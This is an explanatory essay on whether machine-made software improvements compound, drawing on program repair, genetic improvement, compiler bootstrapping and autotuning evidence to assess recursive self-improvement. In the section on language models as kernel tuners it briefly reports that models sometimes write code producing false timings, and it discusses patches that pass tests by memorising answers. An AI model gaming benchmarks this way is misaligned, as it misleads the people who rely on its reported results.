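# What automated program improvement research shows about the pace of recursive self-improvement

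## What would it mean for machine-made improvements to compound?

Automated program improvement uses software to make other software better. A system proposes changes to a program, scores each changed version and keeps the ones that score higher. Researchers have built such systems for decades, mostly for practical purposes such as fixing bugs or cutting running time. Their results also bear on a dispute about what would happen if AI systems took over the design of AI systems. The gains might compound, with each one making the next larger or quicker to find, or the easy gains might run out, so that each round brings less than the last.

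The dispute is about recursive self-improvement, in which an improver's gains make it better at the next round of improvement. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, wrote that such systems did not exist yet but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared" (Der Spiegel, 2026). Programs that improve programs provide many small experiments in this process, with measured results.

### The loop

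A ten-line program is enough to show the method. In 2009 Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, used a short C program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. In Python it looks like this:

```
def gcd(x, y):
    if x == 0:
        print(y)
    while y != 0:
        if x > y:
            x = x - y
        else:
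            y = y - x
    print(x)
    exit()
```

The program has a bug. Given 0 and 55, it prints the correct answer on line 3, then enters the loop and subtracts 0 from 55 forever.

The repair system starts with two tests. The program fails the first, which requires it to print 55 and stop when given 0 and 55. It passes the second, which requires it to print 21 when given 1071 and 1029. The system then proposes changes by deleting, inserting or swapping statements. Even a small program has too many possible changes to try them all, so the system favors lines that ran only in the failing test (here, just line 3) and inserts only copies of statements already in the program.

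The search then runs each variant on the tests and looks for higher scores on a fitness function, which adds up the tests passed. One variant keeps only `print(y)` and `exit()`. It passes the test that the original failed, but on the other test it prints 1029 instead of 21. Another variant inserts `exit()` and an unnecessary `x = x - y` after line 3. It passes both tests, so the search stops. A clean-up step then removes any change that the tests do not require, here the subtraction, and leaves a one-line fix.

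*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the "improver" as the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Here the improver is the repair system, which the exercise leaves unchanged.

Three research fields use versions of this loop. Genetic improvement starts with existing software, mutates and recombines its code, and selects the variants that score best on a goal such as fewer bugs, shorter running time or lower energy use. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) describes the search as running over patches, which are sequences of edits to the original program. It cites a version of Bowtie2, a widely used DNA-sequencing program, that ran 70 times faster on average. To check that a faster version still works, researchers usually run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

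Automated program repair searches for a change that removes a bug. A failing test exposes the bug, and passing tests check that the change preserves the behavior that should stay. *Automatic Software Repair* (2018) traces this use of tests back to work on a toy language in the mid-1990s. Weimer and colleagues' system, later called GenProg, was the first of its kind to work on real, unannotated programs. It repaired ten programs, totaling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average. A patch is plausible if it passes every test used in the search, but it is correct only if it does what the program's users intended, and tests rarely cover all of that.

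Compiler autotuning tries to make a program faster, usually without changing its source code. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run, and it has many settings that affect how fast the result will be. No combination of settings is best for every program and every chip, so an autotuner tries one, times the compiled program and uses the time to choose what to try next. Some autotuners also search over versions of the compiled code.

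Many tools that speed up software don't use the loop. *A Comprehensive Survey of Benchmarks for Automated Improvement of Software's Non-Functional Properties* (2022) found that in 53% of the work it covered, the tool chose its changes without rescoring along the way and typically produced a single new version.

### From better programs to a better improver

The idea that the improver might improve itself is older than any of these fields. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

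The argument implies that machines could design better machines, but it doesn't establish how much better. A machine could design a slightly better machine, which designs one that is better by even less, and even an endless series of such improvements could add up to very little. The philosopher David Chalmers identified the premise that would rule this out and called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase of a given size in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design (quoted in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). Whether anything like this is true is an empirical question.

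Good's argument, applied to a program repair system, needs the system itself to change, so that it finds patches it could not have found before or makes a gain of the same size with less effort. Other kinds of progress are easy to mistake for this. A repair system that fixes a thousand bugs in one program has improved that program without improving itself. Moving the system to a computer twice as fast lets it reach the same patches in half the time, but does not enlarge its reachable set, which is all the program versions it could produce with its present tools and kinds of change.

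*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with building this distinction into the definition of recursive self-improvement, as growth in a system's capacity to improve and not merely in its performance on tasks. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) gives the distinction a form that could be measured. A system shows "positive recursive gain" when it helps build a successor that needs less work than its producer to make a further improvement of similar size, or makes a larger one with the same resources. Sunehag scores each step against the system that produced it because any fixed target gets easier to reach from a closer starting point.

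### A compiler run on itself

A faster improver may still make larger gains if a lack of time had been limiting it. Yudkowsky worked through an example in November 2008, during an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance.

An optimizing compiler makes programs faster without changing what they compute. Suppose someone writes one in the language it compiles and runs it on its own source code, as developers routinely do with real compilers. The output is a faster compiler. Running this faster compiler on the same source code produces the same output again, because it computes exactly the same function as the original, so the gains stop after one round.

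Yudkowsky then pointed out a loophole. A compiler might search through possible optimizations, run out of time before trying them all, and apply whatever it has found. A faster version would get further in the same time. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and 20% more searching brings 20% more optimization (which Yudkowsky admitted was unrealistic), the second pass produces a compiler 0.2 × 1.2 = 24% faster than the original. The third gives 0.2 × 1.24 = 24.8%, and later passes approach 25% but never exceed it.

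The ceiling comes from a simple series. Let g be the gain from the first pass. Let k be the reinvestment factor: how much further improvement each unit of improvement brings about in the next round. The first round adds g, the next adds kg, the one after that k²g, and the total is

S = g + kg + k²g + k³g + …

Multiplying every term by k gives the same series without its first term, so kS = S − g, which gives S = g/(1 − k). In Yudkowsky's example, g and k are both 0.2, so S = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Here g and k are equal only because of the assumption about searching. In general they can differ, and a large g with a small k means a large first improvement followed by very little further improvement.

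The formula holds only while k is below 1. At k = 1, each round adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last. The table keeps the first gain at 20% and varies k.

| k | Total gain after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 24.8% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 54% | 130% | 200% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 60% | 200% | none |
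| 1.1 | 20% | 66% | 319% | none |

After three rounds, processes with k = 0.9 and k = 1.1 are only twelve percentage points apart, although the first is dying out and the second is not. Real measurements are noisy, so a short run of improvements often won't be enough to distinguish them.

Yudkowsky borrowed k from reactor physics, where, as he explained in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, it is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At k = 0.9994 the reaction would have faded. The speed of growth also depends on how long each generation takes. The Chicago reactor doubled so slowly because a small share of its neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. With the same k from prompt neutrons alone, Yudkowsky noted in 2013, it would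 have doubled every tenth of a second. For software, the generation time is how long one full round of improvement takes, including building and testing the result. At k = 1.1 the gain per round doubles in a little over seven rounds, which is about a week if a round takes a day and more than three and a half years if it takes six months.

According to a summary of his December 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a capable improver turned on itself should either flatline or take off, with steady human-scale progress very unlikely. The table suggests why someone might think so, since steady progress needs k to stay close to 1. But the table assumes a constant k, and there is little reason to expect one. Yudkowsky had conceded that nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so k for software could only be a rough average over many different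 discoveries. In the opening essay of his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that tools often help to improve other tools in a circle, and that when conditions suit them they improve together very quickly for a while, but such bursts usually run out soon.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) gave a less optimistic version of the compiler story, in which an optimizer gains perhaps 20% from its first application to itself, 3% from its second, and nothing after a few more. With a constant k of 0.2, the second gain would have been 4%. These numbers are also illustrations, but the pattern is plausible because a search tends to find the big savings first.

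Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, allows k to change over time. His version of k covers AI research as a whole and compares how strongly a gain in AI capability feeds back into research with how quickly further progress gets harder. The ratio of the two can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, then fall below 1 again as the remaining problems get harder. Rapid progress alone is poor evidence of whether the ratio is above 1, since more money or more researchers can produce it while the ratio stays below 1.

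### The part that does not get faster

One reason k might fall is that an improver has several parts, and a gain in one may do nothing for the others. Engineers have a formula for this limit, which comes from Amdahl's (1967) argument against computers built from many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. Amdahl reasoned that even if a specialized machine cut that share by half or a little more, the remaining housekeeping would limit the speed-up to five to seven times, however many processors shared the other work.

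Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but others later wrote the point as a law. If a part that takes up a fraction p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose one round of program improvement takes ten hours, four to propose changes and six to build and test them. If proposing becomes twice as fast, the round takes eight hours, a speed-up of 1.25. If proposing becomes instantaneous, the round still takes six hours, a speed-up of about 1.67. The first doubling saves two hours, and all later doublings together can save only two more. When the part that gets faster accounts for 99% of the time, Dive into Systems' *Parallel Performance Basics* limits the overall speed-up to 100 times, even with a million processors.

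Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but better proposals might mean fewer candidates to test, which would also shorten the six hours of testing. Amdahl wrote that bottlenecks remain because they are hard to remove, but that engineers had removed one after another in the past. How much an improver can speed up its own work depends heavily on whether it can remove such bottlenecks itself.

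### Four checks on the evidence

A reported gain can feed the next round of improvement only if the system keeps it. Liu and colleagues distinguish revising an answer within one task from changing something that later runs will use. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system in which each accepted rewrite of an agent's code becomes the code that the next round edits.

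A gain on the tests may not hold on unseen cases. A program that merely looked up the answers 55 and 21 would pass both tests in the example above. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) describes the general problem of overfitting to tests, in which a patch satisfies the tests but breaks requirements the tests don't cover. Sunehag adds that minimizing work on the tests will select the lookup table if it takes less work to produce than a real solution. The usual safeguard is to score the result on cases that weren't used in the search.

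An improver that never changes can still produce a series of better products, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, such a series does not show that the improver itself has changed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a control in which the initial improver stays fixed while the rest of the system improves. If the version with a revised improver gains no more than this control, from the same start and on the same budget, there is no evidence that revising the improver helped.

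The last check is whether the next gain takes less work. This is the hardest to apply, because progress can speed up even while each comparable gain takes more work, as long as enough people and machines are added. Human effort per improvement can also fall while computation per improvement rises, as in the laboratory Sunehag describes, where AI agents write the code and run the experiments. Anyone who reports that improvements are taking less work has to specify whether they mean researcher hours or machine time.

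## How much have compilers and autotuners gained, and have the gains kept coming?

Researchers have worked on optimizing compilers since about 1955, longer than on most other program improvers. The record covers both what happens when a compiler is run on its own code and how much faster the code compilers produce has become over several decades.

### Compilers that compile themselves

GCC, a widely used free compiler, can compile its own source code. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, building a new version normally takes three stages. The compiler already on the machine compiles the new source code to produce the stage 1 compiler. Stage 1 compiles the same source code to produce stage 2, which compiles it again to produce stage 3.

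Stages 1 and 2 may run at different speeds, because different compilers produced their instructions. But both come from the same source code, so they should turn the same input into the same output. Write C(s) for the program that compiler C produces from source code s, and C₀ for the old compiler on the machine. Then

C₁ = C₀(s), C₂ = C₁(s), C₃ = C₂(s)

C₁ and C₂ perform the same translation, so C₁(s) = C₂(s), which means C₂ = C₃. According to LLVM's *Advanced Build Configurations*, a guide to building the rival compiler Clang, C₂ and C₃ should match bit for bit. The gains therefore end at stage 2, as in Yudkowsky's example of a compiler run on itself.

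Developers use the comparison to catch bugs. According to the GCC installation manual, a difference between stages 2 and 3 probably means that stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly. The same test would flag Yudkowsky's loophole, a compiler that searches until its time runs out, because the faster stage 2 would search further than stage 1 had and produce a different stage 3. Compiler developers would treat this as a defect, since they want the same source code to give the same program every time.

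A compiler can still get faster when it is rebuilt using data on how it runs. In profile-guided optimization, developers first build a version of the compiler that counts how often each part of its code runs. They use it to compile some typical programs, then rebuild it with the counts as a guide to which parts to optimize most. Woerister (2020), in *Exploring PGO for the Rust compiler*, tried this on the compiler for the Rust programming language. The optimized compiler executed only about 5% fewer instructions, but over 20 timed runs of each build, it took 10–16% less time on almost all the real programs. A plausible reason is that the new layout made better use of the processor's instruction cache, a small, fast memory for code. All the timings came from one machine.

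The extra steps almost tripled the time needed to build the compiler. If an ordinary build takes an hour, the new compiler makes up the two additional hours after 13 to 20 hours of compiling. People who use it for months therefore save time overall, but in a loop that did nothing but build the next compiler, each round would take about two and a half times as long as before.

A second round of profiling yields little new information, because the counts depend on the compiler's source code and the programs it is compiling, and neither changes when the compiler gets faster. In LLVM's procedure, the stage 1 compiler builds both the version that collects the counts and the final version, so the optimized compiler is not used to build itself.

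Combining methods doesn't always add much either. Trippelsdorf (2013), in *Compiler speed (vanilla vs. LTO, PGO and LTO+PGO)*, timed four builds of GCC 4.8 as they compiled the web browser Firefox. The ordinary build took 26 minutes and 2 seconds, and the profile-guided one took 23 minutes and 29 seconds. Adding link-time optimization, which optimizes across a program's separate files, to the profile-guided build saved only 7 more seconds. Another GCC developer joked that link-time optimization had little left to improve because a colleague had done too good a job of fixing GCC's source code by hand.

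A new kind of tool can restart the gains. BOLT, a later LLVM tool, rearranges a compiled program using data on how it runs, and it made Clang up to 15% faster on top of both other methods. That speedup came from engineers inventing BOLT, not from Clang compiling itself more often.

### What an autotuner searches

Many of the settings an autotuner searches are flags, which switch a compiler's optimizations on or off. Some autotuners also search for the best order to run the optimizations in. Suppose a program calls `square(3)`, where `square` is a function that multiplies its input by itself. One optimization, inlining, replaces the call with the function's body, giving `3 * 3`. Another, constant folding, does arithmetic during compilation when the numbers are already known. Folding can turn `3 * 3` into `9` only if inlining has already run. Otherwise, the function call is still there when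 folding runs, and the finished program has to do the multiplication every time it runs.

Compiler writers could run folding again at the end, but every extra pass takes time and may interfere with other passes. Kulkarni, Whalley and colleagues note in *Practical Exhaustive Optimization Phase Order Exploration and Evaluation* that experts agree no single order is best for all programs. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of passes. A compiler that runs ten passes, each chosen from 16, has 16¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion.

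Compiler flags can be combined in even more ways. In *OpenTuner*, Ansel, Kamil and colleagues (2014) built a general autotuner and applied it to GCC, among other things. A simplified version of their GCC setup has four overall optimization levels, 176 flags that can be on, off or left at the default, and 145 numerical settings. The full version has about 10⁸⁰⁶ combinations.

To use OpenTuner, a programmer lists the settings and their allowed values, then writes a short function that compiles the target program with given settings, runs it and returns the time. OpenTuner proposes a combination, calls the function and stores the result in a database. Several search methods share the database. One makes random changes to the best combination so far, while another builds new combinations out of the differences between old ones. OpenTuner gives the next test to whichever method t has the highest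 value of

AUCₜ + C √(2 log₂|H| / Hₜ)

The first term is high if the method has recently found new best results. In the second term, |H| is the number of recent tests counted, Hₜ is how many of those used method t, and the constant C sets how strongly to favor methods that have been used less. OpenTuner adjusts its search as it runs by changing how it divides tests among the methods, but it doesn't change the methods themselves.

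Another approach is to train a model on programs that have already been tuned this way. The model predicts good settings for a new program from its features, which avoids most of the compiling and timing. Such models have worked well on small collections of programs, but on a large collection their predictions can be close to random.

### How soon the searches ran out

ATLAS, an early autotuner, concentrated on matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the time in scientific computing. Processors multiply large matrices fastest in blocks small enough to stay in the cache, but the best block size varies from machine to machine. *Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software* (Whaley and Dongarra, 1998) describes how ATLAS searched for it. ATLAS first timed memory accesses to estimate the size of the cache, and simple arithmetic to learn how the processor handled multiplication and addition.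 It then tried a range of block sizes and kept the fastest. Next it tried different amounts of loop unrolling, which repeats the body of a loop so the processor spends less time managing the loop. Finally, it retested the block sizes with the best unrolling. The search took one to two hours for each level of numerical precision.

On 500-by-500 matrices, ATLAS ran 3 to 15 times as fast as a plain Fortran version on the seven machines where Whaley and Dongarra timed both. On ten of eleven machines, it came within about 13% of the speed of the library the manufacturer had optimized for that machine, sometimes above it and sometimes below. So a couple of hours of search replaced a great deal of tedious expert work, but the resulting code was not much faster than what experts could write.

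On an HP machine in the tests, ATLAS reached 606 million arithmetic operations a second, out of a possible 720 million. Even perfect tuning would have made it only 19% faster. Running ATLAS again on that machine would mostly repeat the same search, but it can find new speedups on a new machine.

OpenTuner's gains varied more. In 30-minute searches over GCC's settings, Ansel and colleagues made four programs run between 1.15 and 2.82 times as fast as they did with -O3, GCC's highest standard optimization level. The smallest gain was on a fast Fourier transform that experts had already tuned by hand, where the search helped mainly by turning off GCC's optimizations. The largest was on a simple matrix multiplication, where the improvement came in a few large steps and three settings accounted for about 83% of it. One of those settings permits small changes in how the program rounds numbers,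 so part of the speedup came from relaxing what the program had to compute. On a traveling salesman program, the gain came in many small steps, and no single setting mattered much.

Stencil computations update each point on a grid from its neighbors. Ansel and colleagues knew the best possible result for these programs in advance, because earlier researchers had timed every version in the search space. OpenTuner's median run reached the optimum in fewer than 35 tests on one of them and 25 on another, after which more tests could not improve the result.

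Searches over pass orders show why a good answer can be so easy to find. With only five compiler passes to choose from, there are just under 10 million sequences of ten (5¹⁰), few enough to try them all. *Finding Effective Compilation Sequences* (Almagor, Cooper and colleagues, 2004) reports five such exhaustive searches. About 80% of the local minima, the sequences that no small change improves and where a simple search gets stuck, were within 5–10% of the best sequence. In larger spaces, 200 to 4,550 compilations were enough to find sequences 15–25% better than the compiler's standard one. A simple search usually ends up close to the best result, so a cleverer search has little left to gain.

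*Fast and Effective Orchestration of Compiler Optimizations for Automatic Performance Tuning* introduced a method for choosing among 38 GCC options that improved on its closest rival only by saving time. It needed 57% of the rival's tuning time, but the programs it produced were no faster. On a smaller set of options, where an exhaustive search was possible, the method came within 0.2% of the best result on average. Later tests of the same method on three programs, with newer compilers and a newer processor, found minimal benefit over -O3.

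Changing what a tuner can search may matter more than searching faster. In one OpenTuner project, Ansel and colleagues first represented the choices as a plain list of numbers. The resulting programs were about ten times slower than those they got with a representation that people, rather than OpenTuner, had designed for the problem.

A superoptimizer searches directly for the shortest or fastest sequence of processor instructions that does a given job, rather than choosing among a compiler's optimizations. In *Superoptimizer*, Massalin (1987) tried every sequence of instructions from a chosen set, starting with the shortest. For a function that reports whether a number is negative, zero or positive, the search found a four-instruction program with no jumps, using tricks that a programmer would be unlikely to think of. The program could not be made any shorter with those instructions, because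 every shorter sequence had already failed. Search time also grows quickly with program length. With 20 instructions to choose from, each additional position in the sequence makes the search 20 times as long.

These limits apply to a particular set of choices on a particular machine, but compilers in general have no known final limit. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity cited the "full employment theorem for compiler writers", under which no compiler can produce the best version of every program. A better compiler can therefore always be written, but the theorem doesn't establish how much better. When a reader of *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* asked what compilers could do with ten times the time and resources, the compiler researcher John Regehr replied that nobody really knows.

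### Eighteen years to double

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting made a half-serious estimate of what compiler research had achieved. He assumed that programs run four times as fast when compiled with optimizations as without them, and that compiler research had gone on for 36 years. At that rate, program speed doubles every 18 years, a gain of about 4% a year. Proebsting chose the round numbers partly to echo Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months.

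In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) ran the experiment on a DEC Alpha workstation, using two standard sets of benchmark programs. Optimization made the programs that mostly handle whole numbers 3.3 times as fast on average. Scientific programs, which mostly do floating-point arithmetic, became 8.1 times as fast on average, but two programs with ratios around 17 raised that average, and the median was 5.9. Scott calculated that the averages amount to gains of 2.8% and 4.9% a year over the 45 years since 1955, while hardware was improving by about 60% a year.

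The experiment was biased against compilers, as Scott acknowledged. Even with optimizations off, the compiler for the whole-number programs used some sophisticated techniques, which sped up the unoptimized programs and made the measured gain smaller. Scott replied that these techniques were decades old, and that the annual rate would still be low (3.6% for the whole-number programs) even if useful research began only in the mid-1960s. For the scientific programs, part of the gap may be a difference between compilers, because the optimized figures came from the manufacturer and Scott compiled the unoptimized versions with a different compiler, GNU Fortran.

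A more basic problem is that Scott used only one generation of compilers. Switching off their optimizations gives a rough total for 45 years of research, but doesn't show when the gains came. They could have come steadily, or in a burst in the 1960s followed by very little. Finding out whether gains have slowed requires comparing compilers from different dates.

Kapoulkine (2022), in a blog post also called *On Proebsting's Law*, did this with two versions of LLVM, one from April 2010 and one from August 2020. If speed doubles every 18 years, code from the newer version should have been about 1.5 times as fast. On a library for processing 3D graphics, it was mostly 10–20% faster, a gain of 0.9–1.8% a year, though some routines gained more and a few became slightly slower. Kapoulkine suggested a revised law, in which compilers double computing power "every 50 years, and the interval keeps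 growing".

Kapoulkine made clear that this was a joke based on an evening's work. The test covered one library, and its code was already carefully optimized, which leaves less for a compiler to do. A commenter on *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* illustrated the difference this makes with a calculation on shifted bits. A modern compiler may produce code for it that is six times as fast as a 1990s compiler would, but no faster than the 1990s compiler could manage if the programmer had written the calculation to suit it. Some of the progress in compilers has therefore spared programmers this kind of work. Proebsting himself thought that programmers' productivity might be a better research goal than speed.

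LLVM also became slower at compiling. With optimizations on, the 2020 version took about 2.2 times as long as the 2010 version to compile the same library. The newer version produces somewhat faster programs, but developers also have to compile LLVM itself, so the slowdown affects work on the next version. Faster computers more than made up for this over the decade, but they came from outside the loop in which compilers are used to build better compilers.

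### Speed-ups that come from the measurement

Gains of 1% or 4% a year are small enough to disappear into measurement error. Whaley and Dongarra showed how much the timing method can matter. If a matrix is already in the cache when the clock starts, the program doesn't spend time fetching it from main memory. On one DEC machine, multiplying 60-by-60 matrices appeared three times as fast when they left the data in the cache and took the best of five runs as when they cleared the cache first. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, which were too big to benefit, the two methods differed by about 1%. An autotuner that leaves the data in the cache during timing can choose code that is slower in practice.

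Other sources of error are harder to spot. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, varied details that should not affect a program's speed. One was the order in which the build process joins a program's files together. Another was the total length of the environment variables, which are bits of text, such as the user's name, that the operating system passes to every program. Both change where code and data sit in memory, and so how well they fit the processor's caches. The effect was large enough to change whether -O3 appeared to speed a program up or slow it down, so two researchers with different usernames could reach opposite conclusions about the same optimization.

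Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because every run on one machine may have the same lucky layout. In *STABILIZER*, Curtsinger and Berger (2013) repeatedly moved a program's code and data to new random positions while it ran, so that lucky and unlucky layouts averaged out. They then tested LLVM's standard optimization levels on a large set of benchmark programs. Moving from -O1 to -O2 brought a significant improvement, but they could not distinguish the effect of -O3 over -O2 from random noise.

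This problem affects the evidence on whether improvements are shrinking, since later improvements tend to be small. It doesn't cast doubt on ATLAS's gains of 3 to 15 times over plain Fortran. Woerister's 20 repetitions reduced random variation, but both versions of the Rust compiler had fixed layouts, so repetition alone cannot show how much of the 10–16% improvement would remain with a different layout. An automated search is especially prone to this problem because it tries many versions and keeps whichever looked fastest.

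### Language models as kernel tuners

Since 2025, researchers have also used language models to do an autotuner's job. Much of this work is on GPU kernels, the programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on the graphics processors where AI models run. A conventional autotuner chooses among options that people have listed, but a language model can rewrite the whole kernel. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train, so this work could feed back into AI development more directly than improvements to most other software. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve has already sped up a kernel used to train the company's own models.

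*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 250 tasks. For each task, a model had to write a kernel that gave correct results and ran faster than the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The best models of early 2025 did this on fewer than 20% of the tasks at the first attempt. Current models are much better at programming, but the experiment is still useful because it recorded how success rose with the number of attempts.

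On the middle of three difficulty levels, the model DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch on 4% of the tasks with one attempt each and on 37% with 100. If every attempt on every task had had a 4% chance of success, the model would have beaten PyTorch on 98% of the tasks within 100 attempts (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). The actual figure is much lower because some tasks were harder than others. The model succeeded within a few attempts on some tasks but failed all 100 on most.

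Feedback worked better than repetition alone. When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 received its error messages and timing data after each attempt, its success rate on the same level rose from 36% to 72% within ten rounds. Reported speed-ups still need checking, because models sometimes write code that produces false timings. DeepSeek-R1's trained weights also stayed the same throughout, so the feedback helped it write better kernels for those tasks but would not have made it any better at the start of the next task.

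## What does genetic improvement find, and where does its search slow down?

Genetic improvement edits a program's own code, while most autotuners adjust a compiler's settings, so genetic improvement can reach far more versions of the program. It can also find changes that no compiler would make, because a compiler has to preserve the program's behavior on every input, while a program edited by genetic improvement only has to pass the tests.

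### A program as a list of edits

Most systems store each variant as a list of edits to the original program. Brownlee, Haraldsson and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic Improvement*, describe four basic edits: copying a line to another place, deleting a line, replacing one line with a copy of another, and swapping two lines. Take this Python function, which averages a list of numbers in a wasteful way:

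```
def average(xs):
    total = 0
    xs = sorted(xs)
    for x in xs:
        total = total + x
        n = len(xs)
    return total / n
```

The test requires `average([4, 1, 3, 2])` to return 2.5. The fitness function counts the statements that run during the test, leaving out the `for` line, and a lower count is better. The original runs 11 statements, three outside the loop and two inside it, four times each. Now consider three edits:

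- A deletes `xs = sorted(xs)`.
- B copies `n = len(xs)` to just above the loop.
- C deletes the `n = len(xs)` inside the loop.

| Edits | Test | Statements run |
|---|---|---|
| none | passes | 11 |
| A | passes | 10 |
| B | passes | 12 |
| C | fails | – |
| A and B | passes | 11 |
| B and C | passes | 8 |
| A, B and C | passes | 7 |

B alone makes the program slower, and C alone makes it crash because `n` doesn't exist when the last line uses it. Together, B and C save three statements. A search that accepted only edits that help on their own would find A and then get stuck.

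GEVO, a system for speeding up GPU programs, gets around this by keeping many variants at once (Liou, Wang and colleagues, 2020). It starts with 256 copies of a program and applies three random edits to each. To choose a parent, GEVO draws a few variants at random and takes the fittest, so it sometimes picks a slower variant. It then swaps edits between most pairs of parents, a step called crossover, and each variant has a 30% chance of receiving one new random edit. GEVO runs the new variants on the tests and rejects any that fail. The best quarter of the old generation competes unchanged for a place in the next one, so the search never loses its best result.

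Crossover combines two parents' edits into one list, shuffles it and cuts it in two. If the parents are [B, C] and [A, B], the shuffled list might be B, A, C, B. A cut after the third edit gives one child with edits A, B and C, which runs 7 statements, and another with only B, which runs 12. Suppose a later mutation adds edit D, which swaps `total = 0` with the copied line that now follows it. Their order makes no difference, so the score stays at 7 and D stays in the list.

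After the search, a pruning step removes each edit in turn and rescores the program. Removing D doesn't change the score, so the step drops it. The other three stay, because the program runs 8 statements without A and 11 without C, and crashes without B. A developer should still check the result, because adding decimals in a different order can change the last digit of the sum, and a test on whole numbers won't detect that.

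GenProg's search for bug fixes works much the same way, but stops at the first variant that passes every test. Any such search can try only a tiny share of the possible variants. In *A Survey of Genetic Improvement Search Spaces*, Petke, Alexander and colleagues (2019) count up to λ deletions, λ² copies and λ(λ − 1) swaps in a program of λ lines, for a total of 2λ² single edits. The six lines inside `average` allow 72 single edits and about 373,000 sequences of three. A program of 50,000 lines allows 5 billion single edits, so researchers usually restrict the search to the lines where the program spends most of its time.

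### Seven lines of Bowtie2

*Genetically Improving 50000 Lines of C++* (Langdon and Harman, 2012) reports the field's best-known result, an evolved version of Bowtie2 that ran 70 times faster and gave slightly better matches. Bowtie2 is a 50,000-line program that finds where short DNA sequences from a scanner match the human genome.

The conditions were narrow. Langdon (2015) explains in *Performance of genetic programming optimised Bowtie2 on genome comparison and analytic testing* that the search tuned Bowtie2 for sequences of 36 bases (DNA letters) from one type of scanner, and that the factor of 70 applies to new sequences from the same source. The baseline was a 2011 beta release that its developers had not optimized for this task. The whole improvement came from changing seven lines.

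Langdon then tried both versions on a public benchmark with sequences of 100 to 400 bases. The evolved version was only 8–30% faster, and its share of correct matches was lower by about 0.2 percentage points on the shortest sequences and about 2 on the longest. Most of the original gain therefore came from specializing the program. A lab that processes millions of 36-base sequences would still get the full benefit, but such a gain helps little with the next task.

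Over the next two and a half years, Bowtie2's developers made more than 700 changes by hand, which happened to include three of the seven that the search had found. Langdon applied the other four to the new release, and it became 23–46% faster on the same benchmark. The developers' work still did not include speedups that the search had found in roughly one day of computing. But Langdon was reusing an old patch, so a second round of search, starting from the improved program, would have been a better test of whether the gains continue.

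### A fast program is harder to speed up

GEVO's results come closer to such a test. In their first experiments, Liou, Wang and colleagues ran GEVO for 48 hours on each of 13 standard GPU programs that the compiler had already optimized. GEVO made the programs 49% faster on average and one of them 412% faster, but it found no improvements for three. Many of the gains came from removing synchronization, which makes parallel threads wait for one another. Programmers often add more synchronization than they need, to be safe, and a compiler can't tell which of it is unnecessary.

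In *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization*, Liou, Awan and colleagues (2022) then applied GEVO to two versions of ADEPT, a program that aligns DNA and protein sequences. They used the first working version and a version that an expert had tuned by hand, which ran 20 to 30 times faster than the first. On a P100 graphics processor, GEVO made the first version about 33 times faster and the expert's version 1.28 times faster.

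Nearly all of the 33-fold gain came from one deletion. GEVO removed code that made every thread clear the same piece of memory, which caused the threads to block one another. The expert had also removed this code, so the search could not repeat the gain when it started from the expert's version.

The remaining improvements were harder to find. After a week of searching, GEVO's best variant of the tuned program contained 1,394 edits. Pruning cut these to 17 and lowered the speedup only from 28.9% to 28%, so almost 99% of the edits had added almost nothing. Five of the 17 worked independently and together gave a speedup of about 7%. The other 12 worked only in combination, like B and C in the example, and gave about 17%.

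Most of that 17% came from a group of four edits that changed how threads share data. The search first found the one edit that worked alone, then the second in generation 47, the third in generation 213 and the fourth in generation 221, out of 303. The second and third made the program fail its tests without the first, and the fourth needed all three. In ten separate runs the speedup ranged from 10% to 33%, largely depending on how many edits from such groups each run combined. A search that seems to have stopped improving the program may therefore be one edit short of a further gain, and nobody can tell from its progress so far whether it is.

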